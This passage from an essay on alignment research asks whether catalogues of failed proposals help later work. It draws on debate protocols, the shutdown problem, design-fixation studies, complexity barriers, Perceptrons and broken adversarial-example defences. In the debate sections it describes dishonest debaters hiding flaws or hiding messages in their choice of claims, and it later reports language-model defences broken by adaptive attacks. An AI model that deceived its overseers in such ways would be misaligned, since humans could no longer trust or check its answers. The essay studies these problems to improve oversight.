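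Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier. The experiments showed that human debaters could often create such arguments in ordinary language. But when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. So the evidence that the flaws are hard to find is weaker than the logical construction.

### Making the dishonest side find the mistake

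Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument if it was small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it had many flaws. In 2024, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras used the first approach by making debaters write out the entire argument. This stops dishonest debaters from hiding a flaw, but loses the efficiency that made debate attractive. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen discussed how extensions of this work might relate to obfuscated arguments.

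*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) then gave the debaters different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
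3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If these imply a different answer from the estimator's earlier probability, the prover gains points for having named the direction of the error correctly and loses points for having named it wrongly. A larger difference is worth more points.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2–4 with it. Later rounds are worth more than earlier ones.
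6. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator was from that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten, of which nine are true, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1, and wrong once and lose 0.9. Its average gain is

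0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In the original debate, the honest side needed to find the flaw. Here the estimator only has to give suitably uncertain probabilities, and the dishonest prover gains nothing unless it can find a mistake in them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a certain average score against any estimator if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is "stable". They also prove that for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power limits what the prover can gain by lying. If the prover answers 70% of questions correctly, its average score against that estimator is at most about 70% of the score guaranteed to an honest prover.

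An argument is stable if small doubts about its smaller claims lead to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. If two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to be wrong, only six of the 12 support the drug, which is not a majority. Each of the eight then has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion a 100% chance, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 essential steps has a ρ of 12, because if one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1-in-12 chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail.

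Without stability, a dishonest estimator can spread a large error over many claims, so an honest prover gains little by pointing out any part of it. The method may then reject a true answer, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. Over five rounds, arguments like the one about the drug need on the order of 1,000 debates (4<sup>5</sup>) to produce a useful training signal. If an opponent chose among 12 claims at random, it would take about 250,000 (12<sup>5</sup>).

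This is a precise version of the exception that Barnes and Christiano made for robust arguments. But a long chain of essential steps, like the one in their logical construction, isn't stable, so an honest debater with only that kind of argument still can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only to mitigate the problem. They suggest that proof-checking software might handle mathematical claims, leaving debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know whether stability is necessary or how many important questions have stable arguments.

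It also isn't clear that training would produce the estimator in the proof. The procedure for constructing it uses the right answers at every step, and finding those would take exponential computation. The estimator's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few claims. The results don't deal with systematic errors by human judges or with debaters who hide messages in their choice of claims, a problem that also came up in the ELK prize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend experiments with language models but don't report any.

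The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version. If the proposal had been less precise, they might not have been able to show that anything was wrong.

### How the later researchers used the failures

| | Shutdown | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | 2010 | 2018 |
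| Counterexample | 2014 | 2020 |
| Later answer | 2023 | 2025 |
| Approximate gap between counterexample and answer | 9 years | 5 years |

The dates given for the shutdown problem start from October 2014, when MIRI released *Corrigibility*, according to its announcement, *New paper* (2014). Thornley writes that his theorems build on those of Soares and colleagues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they are targeting the obfuscated arguments problem, and they credit Barnes with the example about prime numbers.

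Publication probably mattered more for the shutdown problem than for obfuscated arguments. Thornley, a philosopher at another institution, could take the shutdown button and most of the requirements from the earlier paper. Irving would have known about obfuscated arguments even if Barnes and Christiano's post had never been published, because he had helped invent debate and had commented on drafts of the post. Barnes later questioned Brown-Cohen and colleagues about their stability requirement.

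Both counterexamples were precise in ways that helped later researchers. Soares and colleagues kept their list of requirements separate from the proposal they broke, so a later researcher could keep the requirements and replace the proposal. They also proved their results for a fully specified agent, so readers could see which assumptions the failures depended on. Barnes and Christiano specified what each debater knows and gave a recipe for constructing the bad argument, so anyone proposing new debate rules can check how those rules handle it. ELK's human simulator is defined exactly only in toy worlds, which makes it harder to prove that a training strategy would exclude it.

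Two successes chosen with hindsight can't show how often published counterexamples help. A better test would start with an old list and trace what happened to every idea on it, including those that nobody took up again. *Corrigibility*, for example, also dismisses penalties for deception and agents that are uncertain about their own goals, each in a few paragraphs. Looking only at utility indifference would miss any useful work that those paragraphs discouraged.

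## What lists of failures did to later work in other fields

Psychologists can test on a small scale how seeing failures affects later work, although nobody can rerun the last few years of alignment research without its published lists. The psychologists give some people a design problem with a flawed solution, give others only the problem, and compare what the two groups produce.

### Designers who see a flawed example

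David Jansson and Steven Smith published the first experiments of this kind in 1991. Student designers worked alone on ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that doesn't spill. Some also saw a picture of an existing design with deliberate faults, including some that contradicted the brief. The brief for the coffee cup, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, forbids straws and mouthpieces. According to *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017), students who saw a picture tended to repeat its main features, even when instructed to avoid particular ones. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

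According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, the original researchers found fixation on examples with four design problems, and among experienced designers too. Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that most attempts by other researchers to reproduce the finding failed, and that what looked like fixation was sometimes closely related to how familiar people were with existing designs. One explanation was that people fixate on an example only if it matches their training. This still has some support, as Chrysikou, Kelly and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Differences in Categorization Learning Can Predict Fixation to Examples* that mechanical engineers often show fixation and product designers less so.

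People with no training in design also copy flawed examples, which the explanation doesn't fully account for. *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2003) tested 89 undergraduates on the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems. One group got only the problem, another also got a flawed example with a description of its elements, and a third got the example with instructions not to reproduce the faulty parts. Students who got the example without the instructions reproduced its elements more than either of the other groups. Those who got the instructions reproduced them no more than students who saw no example. *Following the wrong footsteps* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2005) added an experiment with 60 people who didn't have to think aloud, and again found that such instructions reduced copying.

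People in the second group read a description of what was wrong with the example and still repeated the flaw, so knowing about it wasn't enough to prevent it. An entry in a catalogue of broken proposals usually gives the reader much the same information, a proposal and what is wrong with it. ARC went further in its contest rules and told entrants to avoid the known failures, but many still proposed better labels.

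Other studies disagree about whether warnings work. In earlier experiments by Ward and co-workers, people asked to avoid solutions like the examples produced about as many such solutions as everyone else. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) reports better results from teaching people about fixation itself, but the study included only 12 teams of master's students.

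Even people who teach design can fixate on an example. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) gave 31 people, mostly engineering faculty, 45 minutes to invent ways of shelling peanuts in places without electricity, such as parts of Haiti and West Africa. Twelve of them saw only an example solution, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells and left them mixed with the nuts. They had fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example, and reused more of its features. Another ten saw the example along with analogies, a list of energy sources and other aids meant to reduce fixation. They seemed to reuse fewer of the example's features than the 12 did, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.08), and their number of ideas didn't differ reliably from that of either other group.

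The participants were also only partly aware of the example's influence, so researchers' own accounts of whether a catalogue narrowed their thinking may be unreliable.

People who see an example may record fewer ideas because they spend longer on each one, not because they are fixated. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, reanalysed three earlier studies. In one of them, 55 engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways a growing child could avoid needing a series of bicycles. About half saw an annotated sketch of a modular bike. In two of the three studies, people who saw no example recorded more ideas, but often only in words, while those who saw one recorded fewer in more detail. If a written idea takes one minute and an annotated sketch takes two, a person who writes can record ten ideas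 in ten minutes, while an equally imaginative person who sketches can record only five.

### When a narrower search helps

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas that covered fewer categories and were more similar to the examples, as expected from fixation. But their ideas were also more novel, and solutions that copied more from the examples tended to be better. A single unusual example helped most. Sio and her co-authors suggest that such an example may lead people to search one remote area thoroughly instead of moving between many.

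If that is right, a catalogue could narrow research and still improve it. But the review *Inspiration and fixation* compares 25 studies with a similar design and finds that their methods and results vary widely, which the average hides.

These findings may not carry over to alignment research. The typical participant is a student who sketches for about an hour and never has to build the result. A researcher has years to notice a mistake, but can also spend those years pursuing it, among colleagues who have read the same list.

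There is little good evidence from long projects. In a well-known story, Rolls-Royce engineers developing gas turbines kept the blade shape of older steam turbines for almost a decade, which delayed their use of better materials. Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, points out that such stories are anecdotes whose supporting data are unknown. Successful designers in the case studies he reviewed often developed a few ideas in depth, so staying with an idea for a year may look like persistence even if it looked like fixation after the first hour.

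One of his examples shows how an old design can hide an assumption. The industrial designer Kenneth Grange removed the buffers from a new British train after he and the chief engineer worked out what buffers were for. Engineers had always built locomotives and carriages separately, and the locomotives needed buffers to push carriages around. The new train would never be uncoupled, so it didn't need them.

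Another limitation of the experiments is that they measure fixation, in which designers copy a bad idea, whereas critics of catalogues worry that alignment researchers might avoid a good idea because it resembles a listed failure. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso ask, but do not answer, whether designers keep well away from the designs a patent forbids or work right up to the edge of what it allows.

### Three responses to a counterexample

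Mathematicians have faced that choice many times, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos described how they made it in *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. It is an imaginary classroom discussion, based on the real history of a formula for solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so the same calculation gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

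One student wants to abandon the formula, although it works for most of the solids anyone has tried. Others want to exclude the hollow cube. They can say it isn't a proper polyhedron, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring", or limit the formula to a safe class, such as solids with no dents or holes. These moves protect the formula but don't explain why the hollow cube breaks it. The safe class also leaves out many dented solids for which the formula is true.

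A third response is to look for the step where the proof fails. The proof begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the remaining surface flat on a table. This works for a rubber cube but not for the hollow cube, which has two separate surfaces. The mathematician then adds the hidden condition to the claim, which now covers only solids whose surface can lie flat once a face is removed. The repaired claim excludes the hollow cube because the proof fails for it, and keeps many of the dented solids.

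The failures also led to a better formula. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0, rather than 2 as in the old formula. Later mathematicians found that the result for a connected surface with *g* holes through it is 2 − 2*g*. This gives 2 for an ordinary cube, which has no hole, and 0 for the frame, which has one.

The third response requires a proof to inspect. Alignment strategies rarely come with one, so the builder has to use the breaker's story to work out which assumption failed.

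### Theorems about failed proofs

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems need, went further and proved theorems about why their own proofs kept failing. Their most famous question is whether two classes of problem, P and NP, are the same. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

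In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a large class of methods could never settle whether P equals NP. They considered an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. Many proofs in the field still work if every program can use the same oracle, and theorists say that such proofs "relativize". Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that relativizes would have to give the same answer in both cases, so no such proof can settle the question.

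The oracle that separates the two classes comes from something very like a round of the builder–breaker game. The oracle contains a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to find out whether it contains any string of length 100. Somebody who is handed such a string can check it with one question. A program that has to search can ask, say, a million questions, but there are

2<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>

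possible strings. If the program answers "no" after its search, the breaker adds a string that it never asked about. If it answers "yes" without having found one, the breaker leaves the list empty. The full construction does this to every fast program in turn.

Around 1990, theorists got past this barrier by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials, which let them prove results that are false when programs have access to certain oracles. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique couldn't settle P versus NP either. Their barrier, called algebrization, extends the earlier argument by also giving programs a polynomial version of the oracle.

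Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had meanwhile found a different barrier, which they published as *Natural Proofs* in 1994. It concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates. To show that P and NP differ, it would be enough to show that some problem in NP has no small circuits. The proofs that had worked on weak kinds of circuit mostly looked for a property that

- many functions have,
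- a program can test efficiently, given the function's full table of outputs, and
- no function with a small circuit has.

Cryptographers use small circuits to compute pseudorandom functions, which are supposed to be indistinguishable from random ones. A "natural" proof against small circuits would rely on a property that many random functions have and pseudorandom ones lack, so the property could be used to tell them apart. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, such a proof therefore can't work against small circuits in general. Razborov and Rudich stated this condition, so readers know which assumption would have to be false for the barrier not to hold.

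### A proof designed around the barriers

In *Non-Uniform ACC Circuit Lower Bounds* (2011), Ryan Williams proved a lower bound for ACC circuits, which theorists had failed to do for more than twenty years. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and some of their gates can check whether the number of active inputs is a multiple of a fixed number. By 1987 theorists could prove lower bounds for circuits in which that number was always the same prime, but not for circuits in which it was 6.

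Williams started from an algorithm. He had already shown that a slightly faster way of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 would lead to a proof that some problems have no small circuits. Trying every input takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a circuit with *n* inputs. For ACC circuits he found a method that takes about

2<sup>*n* − *n*<sup>δ</sup></sup>

steps, where δ is a positive number that depends on how many layers there are. If δ were ½, a circuit with 100 inputs would take about 2<sup>90</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>100</sup>. This is useless in practice but enough for the proof, which goes roughly as follows.

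1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has small ACC circuits. NEXP is like NP, but allows exponential time for checking a solution.
2. Any such problem that has a solution then has one that a small ACC circuit can describe, even though the solution itself is exponentially long.
3. A program could guess this circuit and use the fast method to check the solution it describes.
4. That would solve every problem in NEXP faster than an established theorem allows, so the supposition must be false.

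Step 3 depends on the internal structure of ACC circuits, and an oracle could destroy that structure, so the proof doesn't relativize. It also doesn't use a property that many functions share, so it isn't natural in any obvious way. Williams knew which kinds of argument couldn't work and combined others that the barriers didn't cover.

The barriers saved theorists some effort. Anyone with a proposed proof that P differs from NP can check whether it would still work with an oracle, and if it would, it contains a mistake. Xu wanted a barrier like this before ARC relaxed the ELK problem.

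The gains are modest, however. NEXP is a very large class and ACC circuits are weak, and although Cody Murray and Williams extended the result to a smaller class in 2018, P versus NP remains open. *Natural Proofs* may also have discouraged some people from working on circuits, but it is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. When it appeared, seven years had already passed since the 1987 results without a comparable result for gates that count modulo 6.

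### Did *Perceptrons* halt a field?

The standard example of a harmful list of failures is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. It is about the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight that is adjusted during training, adds up the results and fires if the total is above a threshold.

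Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and threshold *t*, it needs

- *t* ≥ 0, so that it stays silent when both inputs are off,
- *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t* and *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*, so that it fires when either is on alone, and
- *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*, so that it stays silent when both are on.

The middle line implies that *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*t* ≥ *t*, which contradicts the last line. So no amount of training can succeed. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can't tell whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd unless at least one of the features it adds up depends on every dot.

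Adding a middle layer solves the problem with two inputs. One middle unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit fires when only the first is active. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. But they doubted that the attractive features of the simple perceptron would carry over, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem.

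The usual story is that the book stopped research on neural networks until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with middle layers. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, tested this story in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996).

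He found that neural network researchers already knew a single layer was limited, but had no good way to train several. Some of the main groups had also moved to other work before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, for example, had turned to signal processing. Elsewhere, a few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s.

Olazaran argues that the belief that Minsky and Papert had disproved the whole neural network approach came largely from the success of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and statements. Supporters of symbolic AI were building their own institutions and competing for much of the same money, and this reading of the book helped justify their choice of approach. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people reinterpreted the book's theorems as results about single-layer networks.

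His history shows that the book did not end a thriving field by itself, but its arguments may still have contributed to the decline. Minsky and Papert had been presenting their results for several years before 1969, so groups that turned away before the book appeared may have been responding to them. Nobody can say how much sooner backpropagation would have caught on if the book had left out its remark about further layers.

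The theorems in *Perceptrons* gave researchers good reason to look for a way to train a middle layer. The book's guess about deeper networks discouraged that work, and although the guess was unproven, it appeared alongside theorems that nobody could fault. In Lakatos's terms, many readers abandoned a claim that others later repaired by adding a condition.

### Surveys of broken defences

In another part of machine learning, the study of adversarial examples, researchers showed failures by measurement rather than by proof. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. From about 2014, researchers published many defenses, and others soon broke most of them.

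*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2017) covered ten methods for detecting altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) covered nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, 2020) added 13 more.

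| Survey | Defences tested | Broken completely | Broken partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 29 | 1 |

Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences to illustrate different lessons, so the total of 30 out of 32 isn't a failure rate for all defences. The 2018 figure is closer to a failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues took every defence of a certain type from a single conference.

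Athalye and colleagues' survey was useful mainly because it explained what the failures had in common. The seven broken defences all disrupted the calculation that standard tests use to search for errors, so the tests found few errors and the designers concluded that few existed. Athalye and colleagues named this fault and listed its warning signs, so other people could check their own work for it. They didn't find it in the other two defences, which both trained the classifier on altered images. Versions of that approach became the standard comparison for new defences.

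In 2019, Carlini and a larger group turned such lessons into guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked designers to state what an attacker knows and how much of an image the attacker may change, to test each defence against attacks designed for it, and to release their code. Another group then set up RobustBench, a public ranking of defences based on the same tests. Some researchers worked instead on certified defences, which come with a proof that no alteration below a stated size will change the classifier's answer.

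The lists didn't stop people from repeating the mistakes. Most of the designers in the 2020 survey had tried to follow the advice about tailored attacks, but their attacks were too weak. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported similar results for 12 defences for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Reading about a failure seems easier than recognising it in one's own work, much as in the coffee cup experiments.

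### Proof, scope and hidden assumptions

The three histories differ in how firmly people had established the failures and in how much they told later researchers about them.

| Failure | Evidence | Stated scope | Assumption to change | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity barriers | Theorems | Precise classes of proof | The proof works with any oracle, or is natural | Williams combined methods outside these classes |
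| Limits of single-layer perceptrons | Theorems | One trained layer | There is no trained middle layer | Researchers eventually learned to train one |
| Doubts about deeper networks | A judgement | Vague | None named | They probably discouraged some research |
| Broken image defences | Measurements | A stated type of attacker | The designer's tests would find the errors | Better tests, but many repeated failures |

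Proving that an approach fails helped later work less than one might expect. Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, yet their book has the worst reputation of the three. The surveys of defences contained hardly any theorems but led directly to new standards. A measured failure shows only that one defence failed, which is narrower than a theorem, but it is hard to dispute and others can reproduce it.

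Stating the scope of a negative result helps only if readers remember it. *Perceptrons* was clear about which networks its theorems covered, but people still applied the theorems to other networks. An author can make this less likely by separating guesses from results and by describing the most similar idea that the failure doesn't rule out.

Failures were most useful when they identified an assumption somebody could change. Complexity theorists learned from oracles to use the details of a computation, and designers learned from the 2018 survey to check whether their tests could find any errors. The definitions that grew out of early attack stories in cryptography were useful in a similar way. But a reader who learned only that deeper networks were probably sterile had nothing specific to try next.

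Three famous cases can't establish a rule, and researchers in a mature field may find it easier to name their assumptions. In all three fields, people could also check a proposed repair. Theorists could go through Williams's proof line by line, and engineers could train a network with a middle layer and see whether it gave the right answers. A researcher who repairs an ELK strategy has no equally direct check for the questions that people can't answer.
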